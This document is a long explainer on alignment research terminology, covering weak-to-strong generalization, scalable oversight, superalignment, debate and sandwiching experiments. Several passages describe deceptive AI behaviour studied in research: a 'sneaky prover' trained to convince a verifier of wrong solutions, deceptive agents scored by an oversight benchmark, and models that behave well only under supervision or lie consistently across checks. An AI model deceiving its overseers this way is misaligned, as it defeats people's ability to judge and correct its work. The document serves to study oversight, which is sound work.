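The vocabulary is confusing partly because the original paper uses one phrase for most of its contributions. Burns and colleagues call the set-up itself *weak-to-strong learning*, while Anthropic calls it *weak-to-strong supervision*. The set-up doesn't prescribe a technique. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed methods "with or without leveraging generalization", and one of their baselines trained the strong student to write critiques that helped the weak supervisor give better labels.

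Strictly speaking, *weak-to-strong generalization* is a possible outcome of this set-up. The agents' second method used weak-to-strong supervision on the coding data, but no such generalization occurred. In both papers, the small model also represents people and the large one a superhuman system, an analogy that a researcher can reject while accepting all the experimental results.

An appendix by Burns and colleagues uses the phrase for a family of techniques, listing "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF, scalable oversight and adversarial training as possible ways to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. Developers would use weak-to-strong techniques to draw out a particular ability, such as recognising whether code contains a vulnerability. They could then use that ability to build a reward model, or just ask the model questions. Whether the term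 "scalable oversight" should cover these techniques is one of the main disputes about its definition.

That plan depends on assumptions that the experiments do not test. It assumes that a model trained only to predict text will not already have long-term goals and be deceiving its developers. It also assumes that concepts such as honesty come naturally to the model, in a form people would endorse if they understood everything it did, and that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes without first settling hard questions about human values. The paper doesn't claim that these assumptions hold by default, and recommends testing them or making them true.

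### A critic that labels nothing

A weak supervisor can give comments instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model then revised it. The critic might only point out that the reasoning had left out a condition, without having to solve the problem or decide whether the answer was right. Similarly, a novice code reviewer could ask what happens when a file is empty without knowing whether the code handles that case.

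On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the strong model solved 71.7% at the first attempt and the critic alone solved 40%. With the critic's comments, the strong model solved 75%, or two more problems. Its score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but by only 1.5 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions.

The researchers also tried deliberately bad critiques. Where they could, they chose one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and reused it on the model's other answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was right:

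| Test | No critique | The weak critic's own comments | One bad critique, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

The critic's comments seem to have mattered on the science questions, because the gain disappeared with the bad critique. On instruction following, even the bad critique produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit may have come from giving the model a second attempt. The experiments did not test revision without any critique, which would have helped separate the two effects.

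Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received a critique. A copy that could see the critique served as the teacher, and a copy that could not see it learned to imitate the teacher. They report that this improved the model over successive rounds. The weak critic still gave no labels, but the method discarded critiques that were irrelevant or had not led to a correct revised answer. Training therefore depended on ground truth, which developers would lack for work that nobody can judge.

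The approach also assumes that the strong model will try to use good advice. A labeller can penalise an answer, but a critic whose comments go only to the strong model cannot stop that model from ignoring them.

### Harder questions and new subjects

*Easy-to-hard generalization* differs from weak-to-strong generalization in that the labels for hard tasks are missing rather than unreliable. Suppose expert reviewers judge 1,000 short code changes correctly and leave the long ones alone. If an agent trained on those verdicts also writes good long changes, that is easy-to-hard generalization. In the weak-to-strong case, a novice judges all the changes and is often wrong about the long ones. Jin and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024) for transferring rewards from easy tasks to hard ones.

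Burns and colleagues also tried this, using correct answers for the easy questions only. On the language tasks, large models often did well after training on easy examples. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the overall score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as with no training or slightly worse.

A developer can turn one problem into the other by discarding the labels the supervisor is least sure about. In experiments, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when it was right about 60% of the time, but stopped helping once it was right about 70% to 80% of the time. The remaining labels were more accurate but covered fewer of the difficult cases.

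*Domain generalization* means applying what a model has learned in one subject to another. An agent that learns from verdicts on Python programs and then drafts good contracts has generalized across domains, even if every verdict was correct and the contracts were no harder than the programs. Leike also calls weak-to-strong generalization quite different from generalization between training and deployment, although similar techniques might help with both.

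Experiments often mix these kinds of generalization. Wen and colleagues trained on easy and medium coding problems, and their test included much harder ones. A student that did well had coped with both unreliable labels and harder problems, and PGR does not separate the two. But when Wen and colleagues report that a method "generalizes" to mathematics, they mean that they repeated the recipe with mathematical training data, and no model had to apply what it learned from chat preferences to a mathematical problem.

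### Superalignment, before and after it was a team

OpenAI introduced the term "superalignment" in July 2023 as the name for both a problem and the new team that would work on it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the problem as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The company gave the team four years and 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It referred to superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence to stress a much higher level of ability.

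The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, run it at very large scale and use it to help align more capable systems. The announcement lists scalable oversight and generalization as separate parts of the training method. Ilya Sutskever and Leike led the team until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both had left the company, according to the online explainer *What is superalignment?*.

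The word had already become looser by December 2023, when Burns and colleagues used it for aligning "superhuman models". A model could be superhuman in that sense and still fall far short of superintelligence. Leike distinguishes the two in an essay from about the same time. He writes that the team's goal was to align superintelligence, but that it was developing techniques for generally superhuman models, for which he gives a rough upper limit in computing power. If those techniques worked, people could align an automated researcher better than themselves at alignment research, which could then work on aligning superintelligence. That researcher might still fail, because the problem could be too hard or even impossible.

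The difference is more than one of degree. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview by Filan published earlier that year, Leike explained that a superintelligent system could do a huge range of tasks and developers would have to align it on all of them, whereas an automated researcher needs to be trustworthy only in its research. Developers would also want much more confidence than a set of experiments can provide, perhaps from a mathematical guarantee. Leike did not know what such a solution would look like. On his account, even a PGR of 1 on every task would not be superalignment, because it would show only that a technique worked for the range of models and tasks tested.

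Later papers define superalignment in terms of training data. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as constructing high-quality training signals, at minimal cost, for tasks that people cannot solve and may not be able to anticipate. The paper also quotes a definition about "supervising, controlling, and governing" superintelligent systems and attributes it partly to OpenAI's announcement. That wording does not appear in the announcement, where OpenAI asks about following human intent.

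Kim and colleagues distinguish a model's *capacity*, the knowledge and skills it contains, from its *capability*, how well it actually performs. With this change, alignment includes closing the gap between the two. They combine performance and good values in a single measure, so getting a model to prove a theorem it already has the skills to prove would count as progress. In OpenAI's original sense, it would count only if the difficulty was that the model wasn't doing what people intended.

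*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* starts from the noise in human judgement. It defines superalignment as designing algorithms that learn from unreliable labels, in a scalable way, when a task is too complex for experts to label and the model is stronger than they are. Under this definition, weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and evaluation are research problems within superalignment. Kim and colleagues instead call superalignment "an extreme case of scalable oversight", because they use "scalable oversight" more broadly. They mean the general problem of supervising work that is too costly or impractical for people to supervise, and superalignment is its hardest version. The first paper means the narrower task of supplying reliable training signals, which is one part of aligning a superhuman model.

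## Whether scalable oversight includes generalization-based methods

Suppose a company wants to train a safer coding agent, but its reviewers often miss vulnerabilities. It can give the reviewers an AI assistant that points out suspicious lines, to improve their verdicts. This is an *overseer-strengthening method*, and nearly everyone would call it scalable oversight. Alternatively, the company can keep the poor verdicts and change the training, hoping that the agent learns to avoid even the vulnerabilities the reviewers miss. Researchers disagree about whether this second approach, a *generalization-based method*, counts as scalable oversight.

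### Where researchers draw the border

Burns and colleagues place their own work outside scalable oversight. They write that scalable oversight techniques aim to improve people's ability to supervise models, whereas their work focuses on "generalizing beyond human supervision". They also say that scalable oversight methods usually exploit some special structure in the task. Critiques, for example, help only if checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. Training that rewards a model's confidence doesn't depend on that difference in difficulty, but the model must already be able to recognize a vulnerability.

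Ansh Radhakrishnan drew the same distinction in a 2023 essay, with help from Buck Shlegeris and two other colleagues. Ordinary supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model. Scalable oversight tries to make the overseer more capable than the system and keep it so as the system improves, often by using the system itself, for instance by making it argue against a copy. Weak-to-strong techniques keep the weaker labeller and try to make the model generalize correctly. Radhakrishnan calls these "orthogonal approaches to the same problem". Although he uses the term "scalable oversight" narrowly, he thinks researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction and mix them freely.

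Other narrow definitions mention only the help that overseers get. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "scalable oversight" for a category of proposals in which an AI assistant helps people evaluate an agent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reviews scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization under separate headings, and describes scalable oversight as enhancing human supervision.

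A broader definition of scalable oversight includes any method that produces good behaviour from limited judgement. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the goal as making AI systems behave as desired without relying on model answers written by people, and lists weak-to-strong generalization as a scalable oversight method. Overman and Bayati also discuss it under the heading "Scalable Oversight", next to debate. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does the same, and describes a "virtuous circle" in which weak AI systems learn from increasingly competent people and then supervise stronger systems. If that circle worked, the two kinds of method would alternate, and calling only half of the circle oversight would be artificial.

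Google DeepMind's researchers take a position in between. They discuss weak-to-strong generalization in their chapter on amplified oversight, but in a passage on "sidestepping" the need to improve human oversight. They describe it as accepting a flawed training signal and changing the model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when several fit the data. A developer might change this bias through the model's architecture, the training objective or the algorithm that adjusts the model.

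They therefore treat it as an answer to the same problem, but not as a way to achieve amplified oversight, which they define as excellent feedback on a single output. They also prefer debate, because they are more hopeful about improving the feedback than about understanding and controlling generalization well enough to rely on it. Their reason is that nobody has a good theory of which inductive biases would guarantee the desired result.

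### Four definitions and a novice's labels

Suppose a novice judges a large number of code changes and is wrong about 20% of them. The company uses these verdicts in two ways, each time with a weak-to-strong technique. It trains one strong model to write code, and another as a reward model that judges code. Both turn out better than the novice. Four definitions published between 2016 and 2024 give different answers about whether this is scalable oversight:

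| Scalable oversight as defined by | The model that writes code | The model that judges code |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: ensuring safe behaviour with limited access to the true objective | Yes, if "limited" can mean inaccurate | Yes, on the same condition |
| Leike and colleagues: training a reinforcement learning agent with sparse human feedback | Only if verdicts are also scarce | Only if it fills in for missing verdicts |
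| Bowman and colleagues: the ability to provide reliable supervision that stays effective | Doubtful | Yes, if its rewards are reliable |
| Shlegeris: assessing whether an AI system's action is good | No | Yes |

The oldest definition is the most favourable to generalization-based methods. Amodei and colleagues, who introduced the problem, described the danger as "bad extrapolations from limited samples". Extrapolating from samples is generalization, and their main framework, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, is a way to do it well. The framework doesn't improve the verdict a user gives after inspecting an office, so it would not count as scalable oversight if the term meant only strengthening the overseer.

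The 2016 proposals are directly linked to weak-to-strong research through weakly supervised learning. Amodei and colleagues pointed to earlier work on it when they proposed distant supervision, which uses "noisy hints" in place of verdicts, and Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as a special type of it. Unlike weak-to-strong learning, the 2016 framework also includes some correct evaluations. The robot's designers could correct its mistakes with more inspections, but more verdicts from the novice would contain the same errors.

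Leike and colleagues were paraphrasing the 2016 problem, but their wording is narrower because "sparse" refers to the quantity of feedback. A company with 50,000 verdicts from a novice has plenty of feedback, though much of it is bad, so their definition fits easy-to-hard generalization better than this case. They also considered the scalable oversight problem narrower than the one they were trying to solve. Recursive reward modelling, which later became a standard example of scalable oversight, therefore went beyond what they meant by the term in 2018.

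Bowman and colleagues give three definitions in one paper. The abstract defines scalable oversight as a problem, so anything that helps solve it could count. The introduction's definition, used in the table, requires reliable supervision. A novice's labels aren't reliable, though one could argue that supervision is "effective" whenever it produces a good model. Later, they define a scalable oversight technique as any technique that lets people reliably use or train a model that is more capable than they are in important ways but not reliably aligned. Weak-to-strong techniques would clearly qualify under this definition if they worked.

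The examples that follow this last definition are much narrower. They include ordinary conversation with the model, debate, critiques that help people supervise, and *market-making*, in which a single debater tries to change a judge's mind as much as possible at each turn. All of them help a person reach a verdict. The omission of generalization-based methods may not have been deliberate, since the paper appeared a year before the first weak-to-strong experiments.

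Under the last definition, from *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, whether a trained model qualifies depends on its job, not on how it generalized. The model that writes code doesn't qualify, because training a model to act doesn't by itself assess its actions. The reward model qualifies because it judges code, even though it learned from the same labels by the same technique. The reward models that Burns and colleagues hoped to build with weak-to-strong techniques would therefore qualify too.

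Defining scalable oversight as a problem doesn't settle the dispute either, because the answer depends on whether the problem is to obtain good feedback or good behaviour. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats it as a problem of supplying human feedback. The paper compares methods by *agent score difference*, which measures how strongly a feedback mechanism favours truth-telling over deception. If a truthful agent earned 0.8 on average and a deceptive one 0.3, the difference would be 0.5. Changing the training objective would not change either score, so a generalization-based method would not increase the difference, even if the trained model became perfectly honest.

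### The "type error" objection

Some participants in online discussions object that researchers shouldn't list scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as alternative ways to align AI systems at all. They call this a *type error*, the programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another kind belongs, such as trying to divide a number by a word. The argument goes roughly like this:

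1. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from an AI system when people can judge only some of its work, or judge it badly.
2. Weak-to-strong generalization is a scaled-down model of that problem, with a small AI model standing in for people.
3. A problem is not a method, and neither is a model of a problem.
4. Only methods can be alternative ways to align an AI system.

It would follow that the usual list is confused.

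The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two premises each describe only one use of a term that has several. When Burns and colleagues list the two terms side by side, they clearly use both to mean methods. The list is fine if we replace the terms with "methods that improve the verdicts" and "methods that change what a model learns from bad verdicts". The objection is a good reason to write more clearly, but not a reason to think the two approaches can't be alternatives.

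A related complaint, which is harder to answer, is that it is often unclear what a company would do differently if it said it used weak-to-strong generalization. A company that says it uses debate can describe the steps, but one that says it uses weak-to-strong generalization might just train on flawed labels and hope that the model generalizes well. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described this as the most extreme version of the generalization approach. The developer collects some preferences, runs ordinary RLHF, and hopes that the model has understood human values from them. Leike expected his audience to be sceptical and said he had been too, but he wanted researchers to run the experiment.

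Google DeepMind's description offers a reasonable test, which is that a generalization-based method must deliberately change what the model learns from the labels. The confidence term passes because it changes the training objective. Ordinary RLHF on poor labels does not pass, though it may still produce weak-to-strong generalization.

Bootstrapping is harder to classify. If each intermediate model gives better labels than the labels it was trained on, bootstrapping strengthens the supervisor at every step through generalization.

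One could also avoid the dispute by treating weak-to-strong generalization as a phenomenon, and a research area, within scalable oversight. Only a full recipe that specifies how supervisors, usually people, provide labels or demonstrations and how the student uses them would then count as an alignment technique. Experiments use small models as supervisors for convenience, and the small models are not meant to decide what a powerful model should value.

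### Methods that do some of each

Even the standard overseer-strengthening methods rely on generalization. Suppose reviewers with an AI assistant judge 10,000 changes, and a reward model trained on their verdicts scores 10 million more. The assistant improved the verdicts, but no reviewer saw any of the changes that the reward model scored. If relying on generalization disqualified a method, recursive reward modelling would not be scalable oversight, and neither would almost any other method that trains a model.

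A more useful distinction is whether the reviewers would have judged an unseen change correctly with the assistant's help. If so, the reward model only has to predict their verdict. If not, it has to judge the change better than they would. Only the second case is weak-to-strong generalization, and the same reward model may have to handle both.

Radhakrishnan proposes a hybrid in which a person compares two answers, with the option of asking the model to critique both, then chooses one and records their confidence in it. A reward model learns either from the confident choices only, or from all of them with an extra training term that encourages confident predictions.

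The critiques strengthen the overseer, and the training term changes how the reward model generalizes. Discarding the uncertain choices is harder to classify, and a supporter of either approach could reasonably count it as an example of theirs. It doesn't improve any individual verdict, but the remaining verdicts are probably more accurate on average.

His other hybrid is easier to separate into parts. A person breaks a task into smaller ones and delegates them to copies of a weak model, as in iterated amplification. The developer then adds random errors to the resulting labels and trains a stronger model on them to imitate the whole arrangement. The hope is that the stronger model will learn something more robust than how to simulate the person and their assistants.

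Suppose the arrangement gives the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the developer flips 10% of the labels at random. The share of correct labels falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The supervision is now worse, so any improvement in the trained model must come from generalization.

Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists eight ways to combine the two approaches. In one, people judge a set of debates, and the developer uses the best available weak-to-strong technique to train its most powerful model on those judgements. That model then judges new debates. Debate is meant to make people better judges, and the training is meant to produce a model that judges better than they do. If the final judge is good, it could be hard to tell whether debate or the weak-to-strong training was responsible.

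Developers can also divide the work by task, using scalable oversight where people can supervise with help and relying on generalization elsewhere, such as where supervision data is very scarce or where judging a task is no easier than doing it. Suppose an agent writes code under close supervision and also plans a company's strategy for the next ten years, which nobody can judge well. Someone using the broad definition could say that scalable oversight covers all of this work, but under the narrow definition it covers only the coding, and the developer can only hope that good habits from coding carry over to the planning. I would want the developer to say which definition it was using.

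A third combination uses generalization as a check. The developer trains an agent with scalable oversight, then evaluates it with a reward model trained on human labels using a weak-to-strong technique. If the reward model gives a low score to work that the assisted reviewers approved, somebody can investigate. A false alarm takes time to investigate but doesn't change the agent. Agreement between the reward model and the reviewers is limited evidence that the work is good, since both depend on human judgement and may share its blind spots.

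Probes, small models that detect something from a larger model's internal activity, can also belong to both kinds of method. Burns and colleagues trained some on weak labels while leaving the large model unchanged. The probes showed much the same pattern as full training, though full training gave better results. Training a vulnerability probe this way would be generalization-based, because the probe might recognise vulnerabilities that its labellers missed. But the probe would also strengthen the overseer, because a reviewer could use it to flag possible vulnerabilities.

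Researchers can also train a probe without any labels. One method looks for a signal inside the model that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a signal for truth should. If "this code is safe" gets 90%, "this code is not safe" should get 10%. This method doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and it involves no flawed labels for the model to generalize beyond.

However, consistency isn't enough to identify the truth. Suppose the text mentions an overconfident engineer who thinks the code is safe. A signal for the engineer's belief would also give 90% and 10%. Google DeepMind's researchers cite later work that found the probes merely picked up whatever features were most prominent in the data.

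Other methods improve the verdicts by changing the work instead of the judge. In his talk, Leike describes an experiment called checkability training, in which three models worked on grade-school mathematics problems:

- An honest prover tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier that it had.
- A sneaky prover tried to convince the verifier of a wrong solution.
- The verifier tried to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

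The provers didn't answer each other as they would in a debate, and they kept the same roles throughout. People then had 45 seconds to judge a solution. As training went on, they became more accurate and faster. When the researchers trained only the honest prover, and only for correctness, people became less accurate.

Leike counts training provers to write for a small model as scalable oversight, which makes sense under the narrow definition because people judge the work better. But the method also depended on generalization, since the provers then wrote more clearly for people, which surprised him. It wasn't weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense, because the training used correct answers.

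Jin and colleagues have a weak critic comment on a strong model's work, and they say their results are promising for both scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. Their method doesn't fit the narrow meaning of either term very well, because the comments don't help anyone judge the strong model's answer and aren't labels. It is easy to classify only as an attempt to solve the problem the two terms share.

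### How the confusion looks in a catalogue

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research areas, lists "Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight" under weak-to-strong generalization. This is the study of capability gaps by Engels and colleagues that Overman and Bayati cite. It examines how well an overseer performs, not what a student learns from the overseer's labels, so it belongs under scalable oversight by the distinction that Burns and colleagues draw.

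The catalogue's entry on weak-to-strong generalization would cover the paper by its own definition, which is using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and give them feedback. That definition is closer to what this reference calls weak-to-strong supervision. The same entry describes the aim as "amplifying weak oversight", which is close to how Radhakrishnan describes the other approach. It also includes a paper titled "Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization", whose title indicates a hybrid.

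This could mislead funders. The catalogue estimates that the area has the equivalent of 2 to 20 people working full-time. A funder who wanted more research on how models learn from bad labels might assume that all of them already study this, when some study how well weak overseers perform.

Forum tags are even looser. On the Alignment Forum, which hosts AI safety research, users have applied the tag *Scalable Oversight* to posts on amplified oversight, automated monitoring and *gradient routing*, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. A developer could use gradient routing to confine a dangerous skill to one part of a model and then delete that part. Tags mainly help people find posts, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thinks the term means, but a search for the phrase will return a mixture of methods.

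### Which methods to compare

If researchers treat the two approaches as separate fields, they may test each new method only against others of its own kind. Suppose a company measures how often different judges are right about a set of code changes. These numbers are invented:

| Source of the verdicts | The verdicts themselves | A reward model with ordinary training | A reward model trained with a confidence term |
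|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Reviewers with AI critiques | 80% | 83% | 84% |

A generalization researcher who studied only unaided reviewers would find that the confidence term improved the reward model from 76% to 82%, while an oversight researcher who used only ordinary training would find that critiques improved it to 83%. Using both reaches only 84%, less than the 89% a reader of both papers might expect from adding the gains, because the two methods correct many of the same mistakes. A company that already pays for critiques would gain 1 point from the confidence term.

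The comparison could also show that each method fixes mistakes the other leaves. Nobody can tell without filling in the whole table. Radhakrishnan recommends that anyone developing a method of one kind compare it with methods of the other kind, or with a hybrid. Burns and colleagues similarly say that their set-up lets researchers compare scalable oversight methods with generalization-based ones.

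OpenAI's early experiments were hard to compare in this way. Leike acknowledges this in his talk, saying that several projects from his time there hadn't measured the right things. The weak-to-strong study compared students with a ceiling. A separate project trained a model to criticise code, and measured how helpful its critiques were and how many planted bugs they caught. The model improved on both measures, but when people used its critiques to tell working programs from faulty ones, the gain could have been due to chance. The checkability experiment measured the accuracy of people in a hurry.

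He proposes treating all of these as attempts at one task, answering a yes-or-no question (such as whether an agent's work harmed anyone) without access to the correct answer. Critiques, clearer solutions and better generalization would then all be ways to get more correct answers from the same model.

Researchers also had a practical reason to keep the experiments apart in 2023. Radhakrishnan explains that a weak model must be able to follow basic instructions before it can take part in a debate or use a critique, and that the best models of the time were barely good enough for scalable oversight. Generalization research is most interesting when the capability gap is large, and its GPT-2-level supervisors were far too weak to use such help. That obstacle has become less serious. The weak supervisor in Anthropic's 2026 experiment had only half a billion parameters, yet Anthropic could include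 a critique-based baseline and score it on the same measure as the generalization-based methods.

### How much rests on a leap of faith

The choice of definition matters most for what people conclude when a developer says that its scalable oversight works. Under the narrow definition, this means that somebody can judge the agent's work, perhaps with a lot of help. Under the broad definition, there might be nobody who can judge it, and the developer might expect the agent to behave well because similar training worked on tasks with known answers. Leike calls this a "leap of faith on generalization". An investor or regulator who heard only the phrase "scalable oversight" could not tell that the developer was relying on such a leap.

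Methods that fit the narrow definition still rely partly on generalization. A developer who trusts the verdict of a debate about unfamiliar mathematics is relying on earlier debates in which the honest side won. Still, an assisted overseer can look for evidence about the particular output, which seems much better than having only a record of success on other outputs.

A developer can also benefit from generalization without taking the leap. Leike suggests using it to reduce the number of verdicts that scalable oversight needs, or as one of many consistency checks. A developer could compare a model's claims with those of copies trained through weak-to-strong techniques, with its answers to the same question asked differently, and with what researchers can read from its internal activity. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check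 raises the ability needed to lie successfully, and the hope is to raise it beyond what the best models have. This would work less well if the checks shared a weakness. For example, copies of one model may have learned the same false belief from the same text.

Leike also gives a rough idea of how much he expected from each approach. He measured the gap between human-level and superhuman models in orders of magnitude of training compute, each a factor of ten, and aimed to cover about four:

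| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 1 |
| Judging work being easier than doing it | at least 1–2 |
| Scalable oversight or other techniques | the remaining 1–2 |

Generalization without special techniques would thus cover about a quarter of the gap. He calls the figures mostly illustrative, and the figure of four is an educated guess. They still suggest that in late 2023 he expected to need both approaches, though he thought either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

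Choosing training tasks well may reduce how far a model has to generalize. Radhakrishnan points out that the tasks people can judge well aren't always easier than the ones they can't, though people often imagine training a model on easy tasks and hoping it behaves well on harder ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have put far more work into cryptography and may be better at evaluating it. A developer could therefore train a model on hard cryptography problems with accurate evaluations, then hope that what it learned carries over to safety research.

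He thinks this would probably be easier than generalizing from bad verdicts or from easy problems, though he admits he isn't very familiar with cryptography. The model would still have to generalize, but from supervision that people have good reason to trust. Researchers would also have difficult tasks with known answers, so they could test both kinds of method before using them where nobody can check the answers. He is still unsure how anyone could become confident in generalization-based methods if the model was working against its overseers.

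## What would count as solving the problem

A method can improve oversight without making it good enough. If an AI assistant raises the share of vulnerabilities that code reviewers catch from 40% to 60%, their company should probably buy it, but still can't rely on the reviews. Researchers have proposed at least seven standards for when oversight is good enough, and a method can meet one while failing another.

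### Training as well as the truth would

The standard for success in the 2016 framework, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, is that an agent shown its true reward on only a few attempts learns almost as quickly and robustly as one shown it on every attempt. The researchers suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts. They thought an effective approach might be a strong first step towards scalable oversight.

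This standard concerns how many verdicts a developer needs and assumes the verdicts are right. An agent could meet it and still keep producing a vulnerability that the experts always approve.

Weak-to-strong researchers vary the quality of the verdicts instead, and their ideal is a PGR of 1. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the goal as drawing out a strong model's abilities as if developers could train it on correct answers.

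A model can have a perfect performance gap recovered (PGR) score and still perform poorly. Suppose the supervisor finds 60% of vulnerabilities and the large model finds 70% after training on correct answers. If the large model also finds 70% after training on the supervisor's labels, its PGR is 1, but it still misses 30% of vulnerabilities.

### Non-experts who match experts

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed judging oversight by whether non-experts with AI help do as well as experts. She suggested "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, then finding ways to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgements. She had GPT-3 in mind, which was trained on far more text about illness than most of its users had read, but doctors still gave better advice.

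Bowman and colleagues turned this into a design for experiments:

1. Researchers choose a task where the model knows more than a typical person but less than an expert.
2. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may train it, question it or set copies of it against each other, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
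4. Experts check the result and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment, eventually on many tasks and with more capable models.

For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Doctors would see the advice only at the end.

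The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, with no corrections from experts. They must also have good reason to believe they have succeeded, because developers of a superhuman model would have no experts to tell them. For example, a group of non-experts that matched doctors at giving medical advice, but couldn't tell its good advice from its bad, would meet only the first requirement.

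One commenter on Cotra's essay pointed out that businesses have faced a similar problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. If that is right, matching experts may be a very demanding standard. Owners still benefit from hiring lawyers without meeting that standard, although they can also sue a lawyer who cheats them.

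Sandwiching experiments also provide little evidence about models that behave well only under supervision. Cotra acknowledged this weakness and was very uncertain how much the experiments would help with the problem, but she hoped they would reveal milder forms of it early enough to study.

### The experiment of 2022

Bowman and colleagues then tried a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with an AI assistant that had 52 billion parameters and was often wrong. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other set was the reading task with a five-minute limit. These were the results:

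| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, but they didn't match the experts. On average, individuals closed 18 points of the 33-point gap with the experts on the exam questions, and 28 of 45 on the reading task. The expert figures are rough, because the exam figure is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score and the reading figure comes from people who had no time limit.

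The experiment also left out some of the hardest parts of sandwiching. Participants could only talk to the model, not train it. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers of a superhuman model could not do this. Each task had only five participants and 100 questions with the assistant, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the reading, both well above the model). Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to study people who know less than the model, but the researchers acknowledge that it also hides cases where the model's help is useless.

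The participants were much worse at knowing when they were right. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%. Only 81% of those answers were correct, so about 16 were wrong, whereas a well-calibrated group would have got about one wrong. Participants sometimes believed the model's false claims because it stated them confidently and they knew too little to check.

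### Answering what you know and trusting the model on the rest

People might also get results like these without judging the model's work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that participants may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

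A rough calculation shows how much a person could gain by accepting the model's answer whenever they would otherwise guess. Suppose they know the answers to 43% of four-choice questions and guess the rest. They will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, like the average participant working alone. The model also scored about 57% when the researchers asked it the questions directly. If the person replaces their guesses with the model's answers, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. The assisted participants averaged 75.4%. This doesn't prove that participants worked this way, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions the person doesn't know, which is probably too generous. Still, the gain on the exams isn't proof of good oversight.

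This strategy gets less useful as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most participants would find hard, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each. They answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so participants would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

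In the second study, 106 people read a model's answers and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got AI-written suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions scored 73%, the group without them 74%, and the model 75%. Research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Beating an unaided person is therefore a weak test, and beating the model is a better one. Neither study shows that sandwiching can't succeed, because both used very simple forms of help. More encouragingly, people in the first study who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions that the model got wrong, where oversight matters most.

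### A perfect overseer, or a proof

Google DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight is the feedback that a fully informed and fully reflective person would give. It doesn't depend on existing experts, so it could apply to mathematics that no living person understands. But nobody can compare actual feedback with this standard directly, because no fully informed and fully reflective person exists. No test can show that the feedback was good enough, although a mistake discovered years later may show that it fell short.

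One standard, from the theory of debate, is a proof that an honest debater can convince the judge of the truth whatever its opponent does, under stated assumptions about what the debaters and the judge can compute. The debate about counting prime numbers is a simple case, in which the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

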